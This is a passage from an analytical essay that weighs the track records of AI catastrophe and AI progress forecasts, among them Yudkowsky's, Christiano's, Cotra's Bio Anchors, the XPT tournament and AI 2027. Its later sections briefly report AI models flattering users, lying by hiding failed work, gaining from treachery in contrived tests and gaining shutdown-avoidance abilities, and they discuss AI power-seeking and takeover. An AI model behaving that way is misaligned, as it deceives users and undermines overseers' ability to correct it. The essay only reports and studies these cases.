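Yudkowsky later recalled that by the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%. Garfinkel thinks the arguments of the time had too many gaps to support a number that high. They usually began with a sudden takeoff, in which one AI gets so far ahead that nobody can correct a mistake in its goals. If AI improves gradually, people may see smaller failures and fix them, and the case for extinction needs other support.

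One commenter who defended Yudkowsky replied that a year-long takeoff would be about as dangerous as a week-long one, and that almost nobody in the field expected it to take twenty years. The commenter put the probability of doom above 50% and thought Yudkowsky had, if anything, been underconfident.

No event can show whether 50% was too high in 2012. Garfinkel's best evidence is that several researchers changed their minds after people published arguments for a slow takeoff some years later. Those who had been sure of a fast takeoff had apparently not dealt with the main objections. But a fast takeoff was only one route to catastrophe, and many of the researchers who stopped expecting one, including Christiano, stayed worried.

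### Whether he owned up

Garfinkel also complained that, as far as he knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this record into account. Yudkowsky had disowned everything he wrote before 2003, but when he discussed his early mistakes, he mostly explained why he had taken so long to worry about AI, not why he had been so sure about nanotechnology.

This was a little unfair, because Yudkowsky had already accepted that the forecast of nanowar before 2015 was wrong. He quoted it in a dialogue published some months before Garfinkel's post and attributed it to "a certain teenaged futurist". In his defence, he said that almost nobody put probability distributions on such things in 1999. He also took some credit for having been "plainly and simply wrong in a way that he noticed", instead of hiding behind a vaguer forecast.

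This public admission is more candid than most pundits manage, but it is weaker as an explanation. His 1999 message did contain a probability, 30%, which was much too low. To judge whether he is making the same mistake about AI, readers need to know why he expected a catastrophe then and what he does differently now.

In November 1999, a member of the same mailing list was more than 99% sure that a fully rational AI would kill everyone if it came before nanotechnology. In *Re: NANO*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked who was more likely to be totally wrong about a controversial question, someone 70% sure or someone 99% sure. If both are well calibrated, it is the person who is 70% sure. He meant that a person who claims 99% on a question like this, with no immediate evidence, probably isn't well calibrated. It is a good argument, and it can also be made against his own present estimate of above 95%.

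### How much a list of misses can show

Garfinkel labelled his examples "cherry-picked" and wrote that a fuller review "would surely give a more positive impression". This selection limits what the examples can prove. If two people each made fifty bold predictions, and one got forty right while the other got ten, a critic could list five embarrassing failures from either of them. A reader who saw only that list couldn't tell which forecaster it described.

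Garfinkel later explained how he chose his examples. While reading old papers and mailing lists to learn the history of the field, he had formed the impression that a dramatic and confident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky at every stage of his career. He planned to argue this using the first examples that came to mind. Then he realised that he couldn't show these were Yudkowsky's main beliefs in each period, and he didn't want to spend the time on a proper audit, so he called the examples cherry-picked and added caveats.

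The argument he abandoned would have been stronger, because a person builds a career on only a few beliefs, and a critic who lists them all has much less freedom to pick only the failures. Yudkowsky's list would include nanotechnology, the institute's own AI and his current forecast of extinction. He was wrong about the first two, and the third is not yet settled.

Some of Yudkowsky's defenders compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly high-school essay that anyone might have written. Garfinkel wasn't persuaded, because very few twenty-year-olds decide that a new technology is likely to kill everyone within a decade, help found an organisation to prevent it and devote years to the work. Youth can't excuse the later items either, since Yudkowsky was in his mid-twenties when he wrote about his small team in 2005 and nearly thirty when he debated Hanson.

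Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, made a better objection, arguing that people who open up a new subject will get things wrong and calling a mixed record "the price of entry". More cautious researchers have cleaner records largely because they never made big claims. A sceptic who said nothing about AI in 2000 has no failed predictions from that year, but also gave nobody a reason to prepare.

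Garfinkel answered that having original ideas and giving reliable probabilities are different skills. The first person to take seriously the theory that covid escaped from a laboratory is not necessarily the best judge of whether it did. Pioneers may be attached to their theories. They may also have reached them first because they needed less evidence than other people, a trait that helps in finding ideas but is bad for estimating probabilities.

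Ngo and Garfinkel disagreed less than their argument suggested. Ngo agreed that there was a good case that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, and he wanted people to take Yudkowsky's ideas seriously rather than copy his numbers. Another commenter pointed out that the numbers do matter to anyone dividing up money. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing an extinction-level pandemic makes a lasting difference in only one future in 10,000, compared with half of futures if the figure is 50%.

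In his reflections, Garfinkel conceded that he had presented the evidence on one side and then judged the overall balance. He wrote that he should have either defended his claim about how much weight to give Yudkowsky or dropped it and offered the post only as evidence. He also thought he might remove an example about "coherence arguments", which use theorems about rational choice to predict how advanced AI would behave, because commenters had shown him a more charitable reading. He stood by his claim that the record suggests a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, and the cases of nanotechnology and the institute's AI support it.

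### What Yudkowsky got right

Yudkowsky's biggest success, his early prediction that AI would matter enormously, is hard to score. He described smarter-than-human AI as the most important technology in the world when few people took the idea seriously, and Garfinkel names him and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as the people most responsible for developing the case that it is dangerous. He deserves a lot of credit for that. But in 2000 he wanted AI built as fast as possible and thought it would rescue humanity, so he recognized its importance before he developed the view of it he is now famous for. His prediction also had no date or probability attached, and his critics could fairly discount it as much as he would discount a vague prediction of theirs.

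His bet with Paul Christiano is much more precise. In late 2021 the two were arguing about how smoothly AI would progress, and they looked for a disagreement that would be settled soon. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which the world's best school-age mathematicians attempt six very hard problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would be able to win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano treated as 16%.

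Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credibility instead of money on whether an AI would win gold. Yudkowsky put the probability at 16% and Christiano at 8%, so if an AI won, an observer who had trusted them equally should then trust Yudkowsky twice as much. Christiano called this one bit of epistemic credit, since log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1. If no AI won, Christiano would gain only log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit, so Yudkowsky would have to lose about eight such bets to offset one win.

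In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI announced gold-medal scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that the Olympiad certified DeepMind's result, while OpenAI tested its model on the problems without entering and published first. The deadline was somewhat unclear because Yudkowsky had once said "by end of 2025", while Christiano had meant an AI built before the contest. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano had asked to use his own, stricter version. The market resolved to yes, and a reader of Christiano's original post said that he confirmed the result.

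Yudkowsky won the bet, but he too had thought a gold medal unlikely. His forecast of 16% gets a Brier score of 0.71 and Christiano's 8% gets 0.85, both far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have got. One reader of the post said 30%, and early traders in the market gave higher probabilities still. The bet is good evidence that Yudkowsky was less surprised than Christiano by the speed of progress in mathematics, but it isn't evidence that he expected it.

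Christiano had also given only a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, which was usually problem six under the forecast's rule. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reports that both systems scored 35 out of 42 in 2025 by solving the first five problems and missing the sixth. His more confident forecast therefore held up in the year he lost the bet.

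Christiano wrote in advance that an AI winning a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. But he also described the bet as mostly a test of his intuition about theorem proving, a field he had never worked in, and some readers thought that even doubling Yudkowsky's credibility was far too much.

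Yudkowsky and Christiano had wanted to bet on something that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he would have more to lose, but they couldn't find a clean disagreement of that kind that would be settled "before the end of days". Yudkowsky did name some events that he thought likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends, or someone spending $10 trillion to train one AI. But he would win bets on these events only if the world ended first. Someone who expects life to go on fairly normally until a sudden catastrophe has very little to bet on, even if they are right.

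### The apocalypses that never came

People who dislike forecasts of AI catastrophe often argue, more broadly than Garfinkel, that predictions of the end of the world always fail. Shendruk's version relies on examples of religious prophecy. Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, more pointedly compares AI forecasts with two famous warnings that scientists wrote about population.

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did to prevent it. Terrible famines struck Bangladesh and other places that decade, but far fewer people died than he predicted. New varieties of wheat and rice helped farmers increase harvests faster than the population grew, and the world now has more than twice as many people as it did when he wrote.

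People who predict catastrophes sometimes claim that their warning averted the disaster. That can happen, and the forecast would then look wrong because the warning had worked. Ehrlich can't use this defence, because he had said it was too late for any programme to prevent the famines. Plant breeders had also been working on the new crops for years before his book came out.

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) can't yet be counted as a failed prediction, whatever one thinks of its model, though people usually mention it alongside predictions that failed. It used a computer model called World3 to track population, food, industry, pollution and natural resources, and presented the results as scenarios based on different sets of assumptions. In the standard run, where the trends of the time continued, industry and population grew beyond what the planet could support and then collapsed, but not until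 the twenty-first century.

Even if every past prediction of apocalypse had clearly failed, that record would only justify starting with a low but nonzero probability for the next one, which is a weaker conclusion than people usually draw. A simple rule that goes back to the mathematician Laplace estimates the chance of an event that has happened zero times in n tries as 1/(n + 2). The next prediction would have about a 1% chance of coming true after 100 failures, and about 0.1% after 1,000. The rule assumes that the predictions are all alike and that we knew nothing about the rate beforehand, so nobody should take these figures too seriously. But 1% is more than the XPT superforecasters' 0.38%.

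### Which past cases are like this one

The number also depends on what we count. If we group AI catastrophe with religious prophecies, there are hundreds of failures and no successes. If we group it with warnings about new technologies, there are many false alarms and some warnings that were right, though none about extinction. We could also count the times a more intelligent kind of creature appeared. Yudkowsky used one such case, the gap between humans and chimpanzees, in his debate with Hanson, and the arrival of humans was bad for many other large animals. These three choices would produce very different forecasts from the same knowledge of AI.

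This reply is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the record of failed apocalyptic predictions settles the matter. It is also suspiciously convenient, because earlier prophets also believed that their time was different. Anyone who wants to exclude AI from that record should identify a relevant difference.

One way to find such a difference is to ask why the earlier forecasts failed and whether forecasters could be making the same mistakes now. Ehrlich extended a trend in population and assumed that farming wouldn't keep up. His failure should worry people who forecast catastrophe by extending a trend in AI ability while assuming that governments and companies will do little about it. It also gives some support to the superforecasters who disagreed with Carlsmith about how people would respond. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was nearly here because laboratories had produced a few impressive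 results. Anyone who expects superintelligence within two or three years could be making the same mistake.

Prophecies based on scripture or numerology are less instructive, because the argument about AI doesn't rely on their methods. But they show how easily sincere, intelligent people can come to believe that they are living in the last days. The number of worried people in the AI safety movement and the strength of their feeling should therefore count for little by themselves, and the movement's forecasts should be judged on the arguments for them.

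### Nobody left to keep the record

The other common reply is that a correct prediction of extinction would leave nobody to record it. Any civilisation that looks back over its history will find that every such prediction failed, whether the danger was tiny or enormous, so it seems we can learn nothing from the record.

Suppose a man eats mushrooms from a patch that is either harmless or so poisonous that each meal kills half the people who eat it. After ten meals he feels fine. Although he could not have observed his own death, he is right to conclude that the mushrooms are probably harmless, because he would have had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving ten meals from a poisonous patch. But a journalist who interviews mushroom pickers would be foolish to infer from their survival that mushrooms are safe, because she can only interview the pickers who survived.

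Philosophers disagree about whether we resemble the man or the journalist when we look back on human history. If we resemble the man, our survival is evidence that past dangers were smaller than predicted, whereas in the journalist's position it is not evidence about their size at all.

The question matters less than it seems to, because the reply applies only to disasters that kill everyone. The famines Ehrlich predicted would have left billions of people alive to say that he had been right. So would most of the wars, plagues and collapses that people have wrongly predicted. Even a forecast of extinction usually has earlier steps that people can watch for. For example, people could see that Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast had failed when the machines he expected by 2010 didn't appear.

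Failed predictions of catastrophe therefore count most against forecasts that name an early, visible step which then doesn't happen, and they are a good reason to distrust anyone who keeps postponing that step. They are a much weaker reason to dismiss current forecasts about AI, because the early step in those forecasts is happening. Companies are building the technology, and it exceeded Christiano's expectations at the Olympiad. We can't infer from Ehrlich's mistake or Yudkowsky's whether people will be able to control what the companies build next.

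## How accurate forecasts of AI progress have been

Many forecasts of AI progress have reached their target dates since 2020, and most were too slow. Superforecasters and AI researchers underestimated the pace of progress. So did some of the best-known forecasters in the AI safety movement, although others in the movement overestimated it.

### What the XPT forecasters expected

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. They covered AI, clean energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. That September, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reported that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall, and that both groups had underestimated AI progress.

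Four of the questions were about how well AI would do on tests. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY tests whether a model understands long passages of text. The last was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what actually happened.

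| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad result surprised the superforecasters even more than it surprised Christiano, who had given it 8%.

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying those ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if the four questions were unrelated. But language models improved faster than people expected, and that alone was enough to make all four forecasts inaccurate, so the fair ratio is much closer to what a single question gives.

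On climate technology, the experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters and less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, and the experts were further off. So the AI experts may have understood AI better than the superforecasters did, or experts may just tend to expect a lot from their own field, which happened to make their forecasts more accurate in AI.

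Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't beat the rule that the current trend will continue.

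Even if the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, the tournament gives little evidence that they also underestimated the dangers of AI. The institute sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the more accurate participants were about as worried as the others. This was a weak test, because only some of the 38 questions were about AI, and someone who foresaw the rise of language models could lose their advantage by doing badly on other subjects, such as hydrogen.

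Superforecasters did badly in another experiment, which the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023 on forecasting AI progress on benchmarks (standard tests that developers give to each new model) such as MATH. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that superforecasters from the company Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margin, and that their forecasts were still too low in the second year, by which time machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved. The Metaculus community and Steinhardt were the best calibrated.

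In a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes that Open Philanthropy reviewed, forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

### Cotra's forecast from biology

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when someone would be able to afford to train AGI. In her report, known as Bio Anchors, she used biology to guess how much computation the training would need. She based one guess on the computing power of a human brain, and another on the total computation in every animal brain over all of evolution, nearly all of it in nematode worms. She weighted the guesses, combined them, and calculated how long the industry would take to reach that much computation.

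Forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend heavily on how fast computation is assumed to grow. If AGI needs a trillion times more computation than companies can use today, and the amount they can use grows by a factor of g each year, AGI is log(10¹²)/log(g) years away. Threefold annual growth gives 25 years and tenfold growth gives 12. Computation here means "effective" computation, which grows when companies buy more chips and when better algorithms get more out of each chip.

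Cotra's central date was in the early 2050s. In February 2026 Scott Alexander reviewed the report in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and found that most of it had held up. AI had improved through ever larger data centres, as the report predicted, and Cotra had come close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would get cheaper. Her big mistake was about algorithms, which she expected to become about 30% more efficient each year. The real figure was about 200%, so efficiency tripled every year. Over ten years, 30% a year compounds to a 14-fold gain and 200% a year to a 59,000-fold gain.

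Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition. It found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved about every 16 months, a gain of roughly 68% a year. She then lowered this figure because she suspected that progress would be slower on a task as broad as general intelligence. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster at the frontier of AI than on easy tasks like the one in the study. She had told readers that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other, an honest and sensible warning that did not make the estimate more accurate.

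When John Crox put measured growth rates into a later version of the model, it gave a date of 2030. Alexander finds this encouraging for forecasting because fixing one or two inputs was enough to produce an answer that looks reasonable today.

Nobody can score Cotra's date yet. Alexander calls it about twenty years too late because most people now expect AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and they could be wrong too. But people have measured how fast algorithms improve, and her assumption about that rate was wrong. Her model also gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as today's typical forecast, so it was too confident as well as too late.

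*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that Alexander was too lenient on the report. It accepts that averaging several guesses works when each has some connection to the truth, but denies that the guess based on nematodes had any. Alexander had answered similar complaints by saying that the highest and lowest guesses cancel out, leaving a sensible one in the middle. The post compares this to an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth but gives a 10% chance to the return of Christ and another 10% to the arrival of aliens. It argues that a prime minister would be right to ask for a new forecast, even though those extremes might also cancel out.

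David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, found a more specific fault, which Alexander shared in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had guessed how inefficient AI was compared with a brain by looking at how other machines compare with nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they contained almost no information about the AI of 2020.

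Yudkowsky criticized Cotra's report at the time. He thought AGI would come sooner, because if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, somebody would find better ones first. Alexander credits his conclusion but not his reasoning, since existing methods turned out to be fast enough. The rival post disagrees, and counts the recent technique of letting models compute for longer before they answer as the kind of new method Yudkowsky had in mind. Either way, Yudkowsky was closer on timing. The advantage of Cotra's model was that other people could find the wrong number in it and replace it.

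Cotra has, by her own account, continued to underestimate AI. She now works at METR, an organisation that measures the difficulty of a task by how long it would take a human expert. In January 2026 the best model succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a person five hours. Cotra forecast that this would rise to 24 hours by December and gave a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. A model released in February reached about 12 hours. That measurement was rough, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks left that were hard enough. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that by March she thought the figure would end the year above 100 hours.

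### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. It is a year-by-year story with few probabilities. It describes a boom in chatbots, a fight between the United States and China over chips, a shift in companies' focus around 2025 from making models bigger to letting them work longer before answering, and the arrival of AI assistants in 2026. All of this happened, though not always in the year he gave.

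Other predictions in the story were wrong. He expected AI propaganda to drive political groups onto separate internets, and new factories to relieve the chip shortage in 2024. He also thought companies would create AI agents partly by training language models to play games such as Diplomacy, but they used problems in coding, mathematics and web research instead. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had been rather lucky with the exact years.

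In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote of Kokotajlo's forecast *What 2026 Looks Like* that "he got it all right", then listed some of its errors. *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) is more careful. It picks out 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and judges 19 fully right, nine partly right or unclear, and seven wrong. The fully right share fell from seven of nine predictions for 2022 to seven of sixteen for 2024. The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition.

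That is an impressive result for a scenario in which each year builds on the one before. But people went back to this essay because it had done well. To find out how much of its success was skill, someone would have to grade other scenarios from 2021, including those now forgotten.

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleagues published a second scenario, AI 2027, in which AI takes over programmers' work early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. They graded its first nine months themselves in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that actual progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

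A pace of 50% means events are happening half as fast as in the scenario. For example, the scenario had the leading company's valuation rise from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. OpenAI was worth $500 billion by October, which took about three times as long, so the pace was roughly a third. The graders sorted the 15 numerical predictions they graded into categories, took an average or median for each category, and then combined the categories. Counting every prediction equally would have produced a higher pace, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the predictions were about computing power, and the graders thought this gave it too much weight.

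The accuracy of AI 2027's scenario varied a lot by measure. It predicted that the best AI score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score rose only to 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The length of coding tasks that AI could handle was either exactly on pace or a third behind, depending on which of two curves is used for comparison. The authors had intended to publish one curve but published the other by mistake.

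AI Futures Project graded the scenario again in August 2026 and put the pace of progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's, with 75% as a working figure. The rise from 65% to 75% does not measure how much AI had sped up, because the graders had dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. This was reasonable for estimating the current pace, but it also removed one of their worst misses. The largest remaining miss was on public concern, which had not risen in the survey they had chosen to measure it.

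The graders in August were Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, according to the AI Futures Project's list of posts, and all three make forecasts for the group. In both rounds they published their figures in a spreadsheet, so anyone can recheck the numerical grades. Their verbal predictions are easier to grade generously. They gave themselves credit for saying that companies would "frequently" update their models, but a reader who would have given them a B or B minus objected that they had never said how often that was.

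### Forecasts for 2025

In late 2024 and early 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict what AI would do by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, later analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Half of the 421 entrants expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. The survey was therefore close to a test of the safety movement's own forecasts.

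| By the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn |
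| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The entrants did well on the benchmarks, apart from Cybench, but much worse on revenue. This was partly because the survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure, but Epoch AI estimates that most would still have been far too low with the right one, because revenue grew almost fivefold in a year. They also overestimated public concern by a factor of three, much as AI 2027 did. People who spend their days thinking about AI may overestimate how much everyone else thinks about it.

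Cotra also entered, and came third. When she reviewed her answers, she found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. Critics usually suspect AI forecasters of the opposite error, overestimating the commercial value of good test scores.

Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no better at forecasting AI benchmark scores a year ahead than those who expected them later. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily have been chance. This makes sense because people who expect the same test scores next year can disagree about what those scores mean. Somebody who expects AI to pass every exam may still think it will take decades to replace workers. A year of accurate benchmark forecasts therefore isn't enough to establish whose view of AGI is right.

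### Sceptics and company leaders

The widest comparison of forecasters is by the writer Benjamin Todd, who argued in a March 2025 article that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared that article and various other forecasts with progress over the next eighteen months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had overestimated it a little.

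Todd himself underestimated AI progress, although critics had accused him of falling for hype. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. AI passed that score by the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies had $100 billion by July. But most forecasters, including Todd, were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

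The biggest surprise was in mathematics. Todd reports that in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, researchers' median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem as important as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Those are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. He writes that AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, although formally validating the result could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

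A median forecast of 2054 leaves a 50% chance of an earlier date, so a proof in 2026 doesn't strictly contradict it. But anyone who thought a proof was likely within two years would have given an earlier median. Todd had put the chance of a proof by the end of 2027 at only 7%.

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted this. When he did so in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". A *Harper's* article written that September said AI was hitting a wall, according to Astral Codex Ten. Both sceptical forecasts failed as clearly as any believer's. Sceptics seldom face the same scrutiny, perhaps because "this won't happen" sounds more like common sense than a prediction.

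Company leaders, by contrast, have predicted faster progress than occurred. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), a scorecard on an anonymous website, notes that Elon Musk has predicted AGI within a year for several years running. It also reports that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code, then narrowed the claim to code at Anthropic when his deadline passed. The scorecard rates none of five such predictions a clear success and dismisses them as marketing.

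Todd's verdict is much more favorable. He found that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it tended to happen in six to eighteen. The two verdicts can be reconciled, because someone who grades by deadline will count most of those predictions as failures, while someone who grades by pace will see a small error. Grading by deadline is the better test of whether to take a leader at his word, but grading by pace is more useful to people preparing for what is coming. Musk does badly even when graded by pace, because he moves the same date back every year.

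All of these comparisons rely on benchmarks and revenue, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities. OpenAI and Google have both published data on how long a task AI can handle in their own research, which is much messier than a test with a clear right answer. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, AI 2027 implied lengths more than 110 times what either company found, and at OpenAI the gap grew between June and October 2026.

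If Naam is right, the 75% grade for AI 2027 is too generous on how much AI speeds up AI research, the measure that matters most to its scenario. His comparison doesn't vindicate the people who expected little progress, because they made their predictions about benchmarks and revenue, and those predictions were wrong. The revenue also reflects more than test scores, since customers are paying for work.

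### From fast progress to catastrophe

Accurate forecasts of how fast AI will progress support only part of the case for catastrophe. In Carlsmith's chain of six steps, they bear on the first two: that people will be able to build powerful AI agents, and that they will have strong reasons to do so. The other steps concern whether the agents will seek power in ways nobody intended, and whether people will be able to stop them. The table shows how the probability of catastrophe estimated by Carlsmith and by the reviewers of his report would change if the first two steps were certain and the other estimates stayed the same.

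| | All six steps | First two steps certain |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 5.1% | 9.9% |
| Superforecasters | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 63% |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | 0.00015% |

Kokotajlo's figure is about 200 times the superforecasters' in both columns, so they could agree completely about how fast AI is improving and still differ by the same factor.

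Leopold Aschenbrenner's views show how separate forecasts of AI progress can be from estimates of the risk. In his review he gave only a 25% chance that anyone could build such systems by 2070. His 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" then forecast AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) judges three of the essay's eight main predictions on track, one clearly wrong, and the rest open or too early to grade. Even if he had raised the 25% to 100%, his estimate of the risk would still be below 3% if he had kept his other answers.

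The speed of AI progress affects the later steps somewhat. If powerful AI arrives in 2030 instead of 2060, researchers will have thirty fewer years to learn how to align it, and governments will have less time to prepare. Someone who now expects faster progress should probably raise their probabilities for those steps too. But how far to raise them depends on how hard alignment is and how well institutions cope under pressure, and a good record of forecasting FrontierMath results isn't evidence about either.

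*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) sets out three claims that many people in the movement share: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world soon afterwards. Williams separates the direction of each claim from its speed and scale. A person could accept all three in full without believing that AI will have bad goals, because none of them concerns AI's goals.

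The XPT found no link between accuracy and views on risk. People who foresaw rapid progress may still understand AI better than others, and so deserve somewhat more trust about its dangers, especially those like Kokotajlo who reasoned about how the technology works instead of only extending a trend. But if accuracy about speed justified trust on everything else, we would also have to trust the company leaders, whose forecasts Todd found only slightly too optimistic, when they say that they can keep their systems under control.

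It would be better to score predictions about goals and control directly, and the Forecasting Research Institute has looked for suitable ones. Its study of 22 forecasters had a worried group, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and a sceptical group, who put it at 0.12%. According to Hadshar and the institute, the two groups worked together to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds as much as possible. A few predictions can already be checked, and they give some evidence.

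In 2021 Kokotajlo predicted that safety researchers would contrive situations in which an AI could gain from treachery, and that people would then argue about what the results meant. Collier agrees that this happened a lot in 2025. But it is a better prediction about researchers than about AI, and Kokotajlo's story included a reason to doubt such results: researchers could also talk the same systems into declaring that Islam is true. If a model will say anything with enough coaxing, its willingness to say something sinister means little. Kokotajlo has since tried to get ChatGPT to declare that Islam is true, and mostly succeeded.

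AI 2027 made more specific predictions about behaviour. It said that by late 2025 the leading model would often flatter its users, and that in a few rigged demonstrations it would lie, for instance by hiding evidence that it had failed at a task. It also said that ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when one chatbot told a user to die. A later self-assessment lists a possible counterexample from 2025, when the chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler, but leaves its status open because users had partly prompted it. If the episode counts, the scenario was too optimistic about how well companies could control their products.

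The AI Digest survey asked entrants to forecast OpenAI's own ratings of the dangers of its models. The median entrant gave a 65% chance that the rating for "model autonomy", which covered such things as avoiding shutdown and self-improvement, would rise from low to medium during 2025, and it did. This is evidence that models are gaining some of the abilities a takeover would need, but not that they are inclined to use them. Entrants gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons would rise. It rose too, but it concerns what people might do with AI rather than what AI might do by itself.

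Two other misses suggest that AI 2027 was too optimistic about the conditions under which companies would have to control AI. It described a leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, which could in principle have used some of that lead to work on safety. By early 2026 its authors put the gap at two months or less, so any company that slowed down on its own would soon be overtaken. They had also expected the leader to be protected against criminal gangs and disloyal staff by mid-2026. In August they judged that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had met that standard, because neither was yet secure against AI agents.

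## Revised timelines and the question of what would count as being wrong

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later during 2025, then earlier three times in 2026. Its members say they are following the evidence. A critic could say they will have a new date ready whatever happens. The dates alone don't show who is right, but one rule helps to separate learning from drift.

### A rule for changing one's mind

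A person's credence today must equal the average of the credences they expect to hold later, with each weighted by how likely they are to end up holding it. LessWrong readers know this as "conservation of expected evidence", the title of an essay Yudkowsky wrote in 2007. For a single warning sign, the rule is

P(doom) = P(sign) × P(doom given sign) + P(no sign) × P(doom given no sign)

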